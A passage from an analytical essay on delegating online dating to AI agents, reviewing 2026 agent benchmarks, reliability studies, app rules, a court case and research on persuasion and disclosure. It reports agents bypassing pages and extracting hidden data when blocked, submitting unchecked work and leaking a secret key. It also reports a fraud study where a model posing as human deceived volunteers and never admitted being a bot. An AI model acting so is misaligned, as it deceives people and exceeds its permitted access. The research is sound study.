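Of the recent tests, iOSWorld comes closest to using a dating app. It has 26 imitation iPhone apps, filled with the messages, payments, trips and contacts of a fictional San Franciscan called Jordan Avery. They include apps for messaging, restaurants and professional networking, but not dating. One of the 133 tasks is to book a table for two at a seafood restaurant at 7 that evening. Working from the screen alone, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, completed 70% of the tasks that needed one app and 20% of those that needed two to eight. The 20% is more relevant to arranging a date, which means moving between a dating app, a calendar and a restaurant's booking page. The model completed only 9% of the tasks that required it to work out one of Jordan's habits, such as the usual route to work.

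Opus 4.6's overall score doubled from 26% to 52% when the researchers also gave it a written list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, with their names and positions. In one task, the agent using only screenshots reached the payment step for a meal, then spent its remaining steps trying to flip a small payment switch. With the list, it finished the whole task in 22 steps. However, only a developer's tool running on a Mac can supply this list for an iPhone, so an agent running on a user's phone without that tool would score closer to 26%.

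### What the long tests found

Agents now do well on short computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Three tests from 2026 use much longer tasks.

Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, compiled 200 tasks for agents to carry out on the live web. They drew on the browsing histories of 248 people in the United States and Britain, and on tasks that they or a language model wrote. Each task has a rubric of separately graded requirements, 6.1 on average. In one task, which is similar to drawing up a shortlist of dating profiles, the user wants ten knee surgeons in New York. The agent must open each surgeon's page, keep only those whose page confirms that they do the right operation, and enter them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, met every requirement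 of this task in 93 steps.

The best model, Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of tasks overall, but its success rate fell from 98% on easy tasks to 72% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones. Opus 4.6 often kept researching until it reached the 100-step limit without writing the requested document. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a long, sensible plan and then stopped. Both models scored zero on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, because they never got past the opening phase. An agent managing thirty dating matches at once would face the same kind of task.

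Some of these failures come from the step limit, since Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed it 200 steps. It was also slow, taking about half an hour for 100 steps, which cost about $2.50. An average user spends 50 minutes a day swiping. In that time, Opus 4.6 would take about 170 steps, enough for about 55 profiles at three steps each. Most people swipe faster than that, but the agent would save the user those 50 minutes.

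*Claw-Anything* (2026) tests personal assistants that can see nearly everything their user does on a computer or phone. It used a language model to invent several months of emails, calendar entries and other activity for each fictional user, including irrelevant and contradictory items. GPT-5.5 completed 34.5% of the 200 tasks on a single try, with each task involving about ten services. Its success rate was 40% when it could work entirely through typed commands and 17% when it also had to operate a phone screen. In most failures, agents found the right information but didn't act on it correctly.

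Claw-Anything also compared tasks that the user asks for with tasks that the agent has to notice for itself. The success rate was 25.9% on the first kind and 6.7% on the second. An agent managing someone's dating life would face the second kind constantly. It would have to notice, without being told, that a promising match wrote on Tuesday and has had no answer, or that Saturday's date clashes with a wedding in the user's calendar.

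*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) sets 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to claim travel expenses using receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank account and an employee number from an old report. New messages can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. Graders check the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

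Agents in this test could click and type well enough, but they lost track of instructions, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. In one task, messages in a team chat changed the rules for approving purchases, and agents kept following the old rules. An agent could make the same mistake if it is booking a table for Thursday and the match writes that she would prefer Friday.

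Agents also act on a view of the page that may be out of date. In another task, an advertisement drifted across a hotel-booking page. The agents saw the button that closed it, but the button had moved by the time they clicked. People close a moving advertisement without thinking. Only 11% of the tasks that people find easy were also easy for agents.

### Why the newest scores look so much higher

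In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it can't be compared directly with the full-completion rate from June, which was less than a third as high. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, full completion counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Opus 4.8's partial score in June was already 54.8%.

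An agent arranging a date could pass nearly every checkpoint and still fail. It might find a suitable woman, write her a charming invitation and book a good restaurant, but tell her the wrong day, so the date would not happen.

| Model | Source of the figure | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
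| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The data company Snorkel AI publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and helped develop the test. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting twice, with quite different results and no explanation. One possible reason is that the test has had two releases with different tasks and grading, which the benchmark tracker Steel.dev calls the main trap in comparing scores. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI and Google used only part of the newer release, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. All three companies ran their tests themselves.

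On Snorkel AI's list, the three entries with partial scores between 68.9% and 73.1% completed 33% to 39% of the tasks in full, so as a rough guess, Astra probably completes over a third of them. That would still be a large improvement in three months, and it suggests that the Odysseys and Claw-Anything results, which come from older models, underestimate what the best agents can do now. Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI says Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

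### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of making an error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the task, it has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of completing a 100-step task.

Noticing and repairing errors changes this a great deal. Call e the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. Only unrepaired errors do damage, so the chance of success is

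(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

With e = 1% and r = 90%, one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

We can use the formula to estimate how reliable each step is from a measured success rate. When Opus 4.8 took one action at a time on OSWorld 2.0, it used about 190 steps per task and completed 18.5% of the tasks. If every step in every task were equally likely to do lasting damage, about 99.1% of its steps did none. If it repaired nine in ten of the errors that now make it fail, its success rate would rise to about 85%.

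The real gain would probably be smaller, because the formula treats all tasks and steps as alike. Length isn't the only reason agents fail. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and completion fell to zero on tasks of more than 163 minutes. Some errors also aren't chance mistakes at a single step. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants will make the same kind of mistake every time, and checking its own work won't help if it checks against the same misunderstanding.

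Current agents also seem to do little to repair their errors. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that every model it examined spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and fixing errors. We can't infer r from this figure, since a quick fix takes little effort. But agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, which suggests that r is well below 90%.

### Which dating mistakes an agent can repair

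An agent can only repair an error that leaves something to repair. Dating actions differ widely in this respect:

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the profile or the search filters | Yes | Some people have seen the old version |
| Passing over a profile | Sometimes, if the app offers an undo button | Usually nothing, unless the person never comes up again |
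| Liking a profile | Partly | The other person may already have seen the like |
| Booking a table | Usually, until a deadline | A cancellation fee |
| Ending a match | Usually not | The conversation is gone |
| Sending a message | No, once the recipient has read it | Her impression of the user |
| Giving out a phone number or address | No | A stranger has it |

If the agent rejects a woman the user would have loved, the mistake is easy to undo in principle, but the agent is unlikely to notice it. A website may show a warning when the agent enters a wrong date in a form, but it would not flag this kind of mistake. The previous section's evidence on predicting attraction suggests that such mistakes would be common, and checking would not reveal them.

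Suppose that 20 of the 100 steps are messages. The agent still makes an error at 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of the errors that can be fixed, but it can't fix a sent message. Its chance of getting through without lasting damage is 0.999^80 × 0.99^20, or about 75%, compared with 90% if messages could be undone too. Each message is about ten times as likely to cause lasting damage as a step that the agent can undo. If the user reads every message before it goes out and catches nine in ten of the bad ones, the chance returns to 90%. Reading twenty short messages takes a few minutes. This is the best argument for using an agent as an assistant rather than a delegate, because the user needs to approve only the few actions that can't be undone.

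The software around the model has to enforce approval by refusing to send anything until the user agrees. Leaving the model to decide when to ask is riskier, since agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed instead. Agents also don't reliably consider side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a programming project to a website as instructed, and published a secret access key that was in one of the files. A delegate that can read its user's email could reveal equally private information to a match.

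In another way, the formula overstates the risk of failure in dating. It describes one chain of steps in which any mistake ruins the whole task, whereas a search for a partner consists of many short chains. If handling one match takes 15 steps and the agent corrects none of its mistakes, it finishes without error 86% of the time. On average, it spoils between one and two matches out of ten, and the user can still meet the others. This is a modest loss for the user, but it may not be for the people whose conversations the agent spoiled.

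Some errors affect every conversation at once. If the age filter is wrong, the agent pursues the wrong people for weeks, and a false statement in the profile misleads everyone who reads it. If the company closes the account, all the conversations end. An agent should therefore take the most care over settings, private information and the app's rules, even though most of its steps involve none of these.

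### Succeeding every time

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how reliable they are. If an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, its user soon learns which tasks to give it. But a user can never rely on an agent that has an even chance of failing at every task.

In *Claw-Anything*, success depended partly on the task and partly on the run. The researchers ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 53.5% of the tasks and all three times on 20.0%. If every run had independently had a 34.5% chance of success, those figures would have been 72% and 4%, so the model must handle some tasks better than others. It failed all three runs on just under half of the tasks, and on about a third its results varied between runs.

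A company can therefore impress people by showing the best of three runs, but a user gets only one run with each match because he can't send three first messages and keep the one that worked.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One consists of 165 general research questions that require browsing and working with files. In the other, the agent serves airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were.

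They split reliability into four parts and measured these in twelve ways:

| Part | Question it answers | What it could mean in dating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | It turns down a profile today that it would have liked yesterday |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | It fails after the app moves a button |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | It is certain about a message that it should have shown to the user |
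| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | It gives a stranger the user's address |

The researchers measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is good, so readers also need the success rate.

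Over two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the more open-ended research questions. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. A user who asks for "someone kind" might therefore get a different shortlist from one who asks for "a kind person".

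The newest models did break fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. But on the research questions, they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This weakens the case for a popular compromise, in which the agent acts alone when its confidence is high and asks the user when it is low. In dating, it is safer to decide when the agent needs approval based on what is at stake than on its confidence.

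The study covers only two sets of tasks, runs the agent in only one way on each, and does not include models as new as GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that inconsistency may benefit creative work, where an agent can take a different route each time. A dating-app user would want the agent to vary its opening lines from woman to woman but get names, dates and places right every time.

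The more a user delegates to an agent, the more reliable it needs to be. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Given one task a day, such an agent would complete a week without a failure about 48% of the time (0.9^7). A user who supervised the agent would catch many of its failures, but if he let it act alone, he might first learn of one from the woman involved.

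### What the apps' rules allow

All of these tests ran on sites where agents were free to work. XLANG Lab built its own copies of websites, partly because live sites block automated visitors. The Odysseys tasks use the live web, but the researchers screened out tasks that required logging in and designed the rest around browsing and comparing rather than buying things or submitting forms. Dating apps, however, require an account, and the app's owner decides who may use it.

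The 2025 terms of use for Tinder and Hinge, both owned by Match Group, forbid people to access the service through a robot or other automatic process, or to use outside software that interacts with it, without the company's written consent. Bumble's 2025 rules forbid using automation or scripts to influence matching and conversations. A delegate that swipes and writes on its own would break the rules of all three apps. An assistant that operates the app but waits for approval before sending would probably break them too, because software is still operating the account. An adviser that suggests a reply for the user to type does not operate the app. Companies can also build agents into their own services, as Meta has done with the assistant in Facebook Dating.

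Identity checks have also become stricter. In 2025 Tinder began to require a face check of new users, first in California and then in more American states. The user records a short video of his face, and software tests whether he is a live person, whether his face matches the photos in his profile, and whether it already appears on other accounts. Hinge and Bumble also offer checks that compare a new selfie with the profile, and Bumble has added an optional check of an official ID. An agent has no face or passport, so the user has to complete these checks himself. Passing them establishes who owns the account but doesn't give him permission to automate it.

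An agent may also break rules that its user never meant to break. *OSWorld 2.0* reviews 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the visible page instead of using it as a person would, and in about 14% it extracted data that the page kept hidden. This usually happened when it met an obstacle. On a dating app, a user could lose his account over such behaviour, even if he had only asked for a list of interesting profiles.

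### Amazon against Perplexity

Breaking an app's terms is a matter between the user and the company, but American courts have just begun to decide whether an agent also breaks the law when it enters a website against the owner's wishes. The leading case involves Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering private customer accounts. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* dates the lawsuit to November 2025, whereas Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* dates a warning letter to that month and the lawsuit to March 2026.

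In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without permission and taking information from them. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It reasoned that Comet's agent acts on a user's instructions, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. The court wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

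The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-access laws it had relied on. That is narrower than a general right to send software to any website, though supporters of agents could read the ruling that way. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, comes close to that reading when he writes that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon can argue its case again, and other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling.

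For dating, the court's reasoning helps agent developers more than users. A developer sued by a dating company under the same law could cite this decision. But if the user is the one who accesses the app, he is also the one who agreed to its terms, and the ruling does not stop Tinder, Hinge or Bumble from closing his account.

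## Writing to matches and whether they accept an agent

Once the user has a working account and some matches, the next step is to write to them. This seems like the easiest step to hand to an agent because language models are best at producing text, but even a good message helps only if the recipient is willing to hear from a machine or doesn't know that one wrote it.

### A week of texting with a hidden model

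The closest test of how well a model can write to matches comes from research on fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether a model could do the work of people whom criminal gangs force to befriend strangers online. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to pass for a human. The conversations stayed platonic, and the volunteers did not know that one partner was a machine.

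Twenty-two volunteers finished the week and rated how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the agent more. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the small difference in reliability could have been due to chance. They had also sent the agent most of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners.

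With 22 people, that means about ten said yes to the agent and four to the human partner. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful. The gap could also be due to chance. Chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in thirty if the four who said yes to the human partner also said yes to the agent, and nearly one time in five if none of them did. The difference in trust is better evidence because it uses scores from everyone.

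The set-up favoured the agent in two ways that dating would not. Its human rivals were chatting as part of their regular work, so they had less reason to be attentive than a man looking for a wife. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking for a week, while a match can stop replying after one dull message. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a match would reply to an agent's first message.

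Some volunteers briefly suspected the agent, but nearly all of them concluded that it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. A woman who learns that agents are common on her app might reexamine her own conversations in the same way.

Asking the agent directly would not have revealed that it was a bot. The researchers gave the same character to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it was. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

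### Persuading people in a text chat

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, a model or a human argued for a position on British policy in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

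| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Models limited to human length and speed | About 10 points |
| Models without limits | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They still lost to the models, and coaching did not close the gap. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

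The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

The limited models are more relevant to dating, since few people want an instant 294-word reply full of facts. They were still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and most users write like ordinary people. The limited models also seemed more human to the people they talked to than the unlimited models did, although those people enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood.

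Arguing about policy is very different from flirting, but the fourth experiment came a little closer because it asked people to do something. After a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The models' effect on political opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. An agent's effect on a woman needs to last only a few days to get a first date, but a relationship needs her interest to last much longer.

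Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The number of inaccurate claims a partner made was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had made things up. A match would probably not notice if an agent invented a detail about its user, as the WIRED reporter's digital twin did.

Neither team studied how recipients respond when they know they are talking to a model, and no person had to take over a conversation that a model had started. In the fraud study, recipients trusted a character with an invented past, so no real person could have met them as that character.

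### Willing to send, unwilling to receive

Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, analysed a survey of users of the dating platform Fledge.Love. In November and December 2025, the platform showed users mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them, and 2,617 people responded. The survey asked how they would feel if the agent talked with a potential partner while they were away. They could answer that they wanted to try it, might try it, or did not want an agent responding for them. It also asked the same people how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them. They could answer that they would engage with it, might engage with it, found it weird and wanted only a real person, or would react negatively.

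The researchers merged the last two answers, so that both questions had three levels, and compared each person's two answers:

| Each person's pair of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Rejects both sending and receiving | 36.1% |
| Answers "might" to both | 10.1% |
| Fully accepts both | 11.0% |
| More willing to send than to receive | 40.7% |
| More willing to receive than to send | 2.1% |

Among people who answered differently about sending an agent and receiving one, those who preferred sending outnumbered those who preferred receiving by 19 to 1. The researchers also grouped respondents by their answers to all seven questions about agents. In one group, which included about a quarter of respondents, 98% wanted or might want their own agent, but only 10% would fully engage with someone else's.

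To estimate how often a willing sender would meet a willing recipient, Leshchikova and colleagues imagined pairing users at random. They counted directed pairs, which means that Adam's agent writing to Fay and Fay's agent writing to Adam are separate cases. A statistical model of the answers gave each person a probability of accepting each role. If the two people in a pair are independent, the share of pairs that work is

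average willingness to send × average willingness to receive.

The result depends on how you count people who said "might". Counting only full acceptance gives 0.38 × 0.12, or about 4%. Counting each "might" as half a yes gives 0.50 × 0.26, or about 13%.

These figures are too low for a user who has already decided to send an agent, because they include pairs in which the first person would not send one. That user's chances depend only on whether the recipient would engage, and 12% to 26% of recipients would. Women were less willing than men, and 8% to 21% of them would engage with a man's agent.

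Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a man's matches reply when he writes to them himself, and that a woman's view of agents is unrelated to whether she likes him. From 100 matches, he would get 50 replies by writing himself and between 4 and 11 if an openly labelled agent wrote for him. He would need five to twelve times as many matches to get 50 replies through the agent.

The survey measures what people say about a mock-up, and they may act differently when they receive a charming message. All respondents volunteered through a prompt on a single platform, and about nine in ten answered in Russian, so the percentages may not hold in Britain or America. The 232 people who took the English version chose the outright rejections somewhat more often than Russian speakers with similar attitudes, but that is a small group.

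The two questions differ in more than the role. "Trying" an agent is a small commitment, and the question about receiving offered two ways to refuse, while the question about sending offered one. These differences may explain some of the 19-to-1 imbalance. The researchers recommend a follow-up experiment that changes only the role.

*Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, two of whom, Daria Leshchikova and Valerii Klimov, work at a company called Fleamily. The paper doesn't explain the company's connection to Fledge.Love, but it discloses that the platform designed and ran the survey for product research. Deliberate slanting seems unlikely, because a company that hoped to sell dating agents would gain little from the finding that most people don't want to hear from one. Other researchers can also check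 the analysis using the anonymised answers, which the team released.

A companion survey of 2,894 users of the same platform suggests that people object less to AI that isn't involved in their conversations with matches. Among those who gave a rating, about 80% were interested in an AI-written description of how compatible they might be with another user, 79% in an AI summary of their personality test, and 62% in tips on what to write to a match.

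### What senders and recipients say

Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University in Germany, recruited 45 dating-app users from English-language online dating communities and interviewed them about AI-written messages. According to the university's *Love at first prompt?*, 23 had used a model for their profile or messages, and 22 had confirmed or suspected that a match had done so.

Most of the senders did not think they were cheating. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a summary from an institute that Ante co-founded, describes a woman who called herself "great in person but terrible at texting" and used AI to put thoughts she already had into words. Another interviewee, who was writing in a second language, used AI so that matches would judge personality and not grammar. Others saw early messages as a numbers game to get through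 before the real conversation on the date.

Recipients of AI-written messages used words such as "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that AI had written her messages. Others had begun to test their matches, for example by making a typo or using slang to see whether the match would do the same. They were suspicious of replies that were polished or came too quickly, so they probably also suspected some people who just write well.

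Some senders dreaded the first date because they would have to be as witty as their messages. One compared it to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. In several accounts the date went badly because the sender seemed different in person than in the chat. This suggests that trust built through a model's messages does not easily carry over to its user, although an interview study can't show how often it fails to.

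Ante's method may also exaggerate the division between the two sides. People who never noticed that they were receiving AI-written messages could not have volunteered as recipients, and those who noticed but didn't care had little reason to. We can learn from his interviews why some people feel betrayed, but not what share of recipients would.

### What changes when the recipient knows

The strongest results for models come from people who did not know they were talking to one, and several experiments suggest that people respond less favourably when they know. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online reviews, summarises 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a piece of writing and varied who they said had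 written it. Readers thought less of it when told that AI had written it or had helped a person write it.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The two results may be compatible, because a dating message is also evidence about its writer. A reader can judge an argument about tax without knowing who wrote it. But when a man writes a woman a funny message about something in her profile, she learns that he is funny and that he read her profile. She learns neither if a model wrote the message, even though the joke is just as good. Experiments on this question do not all agree, and how natural a message sounds may matter as much as who people think wrote it.

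A calculation with invented numbers shows how hidden AI affects everyone's messages. Suppose 200 men write to a woman, and she would end up liking 100 of them. Of those 100, 60 can write a funny first message, compared with 20 of the other 100. A funny message then raises the chance that she would like the writer from 50% to 75%, because 60 of the 80 funny messages come from men she would like.

If a quarter of the men in each group secretly use a model that is always funny, 70 of the first hundred and 40 of the second send funny messages, and her chance of liking a funny writer drops to 64%. (A quarter is realistic, since Blockchain Research Lab cites a survey in which 26% of American singles had used AI to help with dating.) This hurts the men who wrote their own jokes, although they did nothing wrong. If every AI-written message were honestly labelled, her chance of liking a man who wrote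 his own joke would return to 75%, while her chance of liking a man with a labelled joke would be 50%. A man who uses a model therefore does better by hiding it (64% instead of 50%), so voluntary labels are unlikely to become common on their own.

### Agents among people who agree to them

One solution is to let agents talk openly to people who have chosen to hear from them. PsyPost's *Experts warn of an intimate authenticity crisis* describes a version of this from Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of Bumble, in which each user has an AI "dating concierge" and the concierges date one another to find promising pairs. Nobody would be deceived about who was writing. The loss of trust might also be smaller, because people would know that agents write the first messages rather than suspect it. Research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* finds the loss of trust in settings where people believe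 that only some of the writing comes from AI.

The survey from Fledge.Love suggests that some users would join such a pool. When Leshchikova and colleagues ranked people by their other answers, 38% of the top quarter said they would fully engage with an agent, and none of the bottom quarter did. A few questions are therefore enough to find the willing recipients. Asking each user outright whether she accepts messages from agents would be simpler and more respectful, and the researchers also argue for such a setting in the app.

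But the pool would be small, because only 11% of respondents fully accepted both roles. An app that let people send an agent only if they would probably accept one themselves would exclude about 65% of likely senders. Because women were more reluctant, a pool for straight daters would probably contain too many men. The people keenest on agents also tended to be those whose matches rarely turned into conversations and who felt bad about it. A company that advertised to them would be selling an unproven product to people who are already discouraged.

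It is also unclear what the agents would achieve by talking. Simulated dates have so far predicted attraction between strangers no better than a simple statistical formula. Two agents could usefully check whether both people want children, or find an evening when both are free, but an app could do most of this with a form.

### Is borrowing words ordinary help?

Defenders of hidden AI use can argue that people have always had help with courtship. Friends suggest replies and sisters read profiles, and nobody expects people to disclose it. On this view, a model gives shy people and those writing in a second language the help that popular people already get from their friends. Ante himself thinks that outright bans would be hard to enforce and could punish people with good reasons to use AI. He proposes optional disclosure that an app can verify.

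An agent that only gives advice is much like a friend who helps with messages. If the user asks how to sound less stiff and then writes the message himself, the recipient learns roughly what she would have learned if a friend had helped him. The comparison is weaker when he pastes in one generated message after another, because few friends write every line for weeks, and the recipient comes to like a way of talking that he won't use on the date.

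The comparison fails with a delegate. A woman who writes about her father's illness believes her match is reading it, but he may be asleep and may later see only a summary. Being wrong about whether he is in the conversation at all is more serious than being wrong about how well he writes. She has also given something private to software she did not agree to use. A better model would not resolve this objection, because it does not depend on the quality of the messages.

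The more a user delegates to a model, the more he should disclose. If he only asks it for advice, he can reasonably keep that private. If it writes most of his messages, he would do well to tell his match before the first date, so that she can decide whether she minds. An agent that talks to matches on his behalf should identify itself in its first message, because they can't refuse to talk to an agent if they don't know it is one.

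### What the law requires

The law requires less of private users than this. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A dating company that offered delegates in the EU would have to make sure that recipients knew. But this duty falls on the provider, and the Act's rules for users of AI systems exempt people acting in a purely personal capacity. A chatbot that drafts a message for its user to send does not interact with the recipient, so ghostwritten messages seem to fall outside the rule.

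American state laws on disclosing bots mostly concern commerce, and none of the three described here was written for dating. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids people to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Maine's law covers chatbots used in trade. Utah's general rule requires disclosure in consumer transactions only when the customer asks.

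California and New York also have newer laws on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. The companies that run these chatbots must tell users that they are not talking to a human, although California requires this only where a reasonable person could be misled. It is unclear whether a woman who receives messages from a match's agent counts as a user of that agent. A man who sets up his own agent and doesn't tell her probably breaks none of these state laws as long as he isn't trying to get money from her, but he does break the terms of Tinder, Hinge and Bumble.

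## Meeting in person and the value of AI advice

When a match agrees to meet, the user has to go himself, and only he can decide whether he wants a second date. An agent can still help before and after the date, such as by booking the table or drafting a message. Some people would even welcome an AI-written rejection. In ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), Dani Cohen, a San Diego business owner, preferred one to silence from someone she had been out with a few times. Marie Lansley, the San Franciscan who tried Known, told the same reporter that AI makes dating more efficient but that the chemistry is "always going to be analog".

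The model can only advise the user about the date itself. It can help him prepare, and it can go over the evening with him later, as in the Reddit user's plan.

### What the adviser knows about the evening

After a date, the model usually has only the user's written account, which doesn't establish what the woman thought and conveys little of how either of them sounded. The user also leaves things out because they embarrass him or because he didn't notice them. For example, he might talk for two hours of a three-hour date and sincerely report that the conversation flowed.

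Kyle's secret recordings gave Claude more information because they captured both sides of the conversation. But a transcript wouldn't show that a woman kept glancing at the door or why she turned down a second date. A friend who introduced the couple might know both.

### What trials of AI advice have found

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among those who had discussed relationships, 70.5% said they had followed it. People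 followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

The advice did not make participants measurably happier. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety and related matters into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group (by 0.09), and at the follow-up the two groups were indistinguishable. People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A dater who takes his model's advice and feels better could therefore easily give the advice too much credit.

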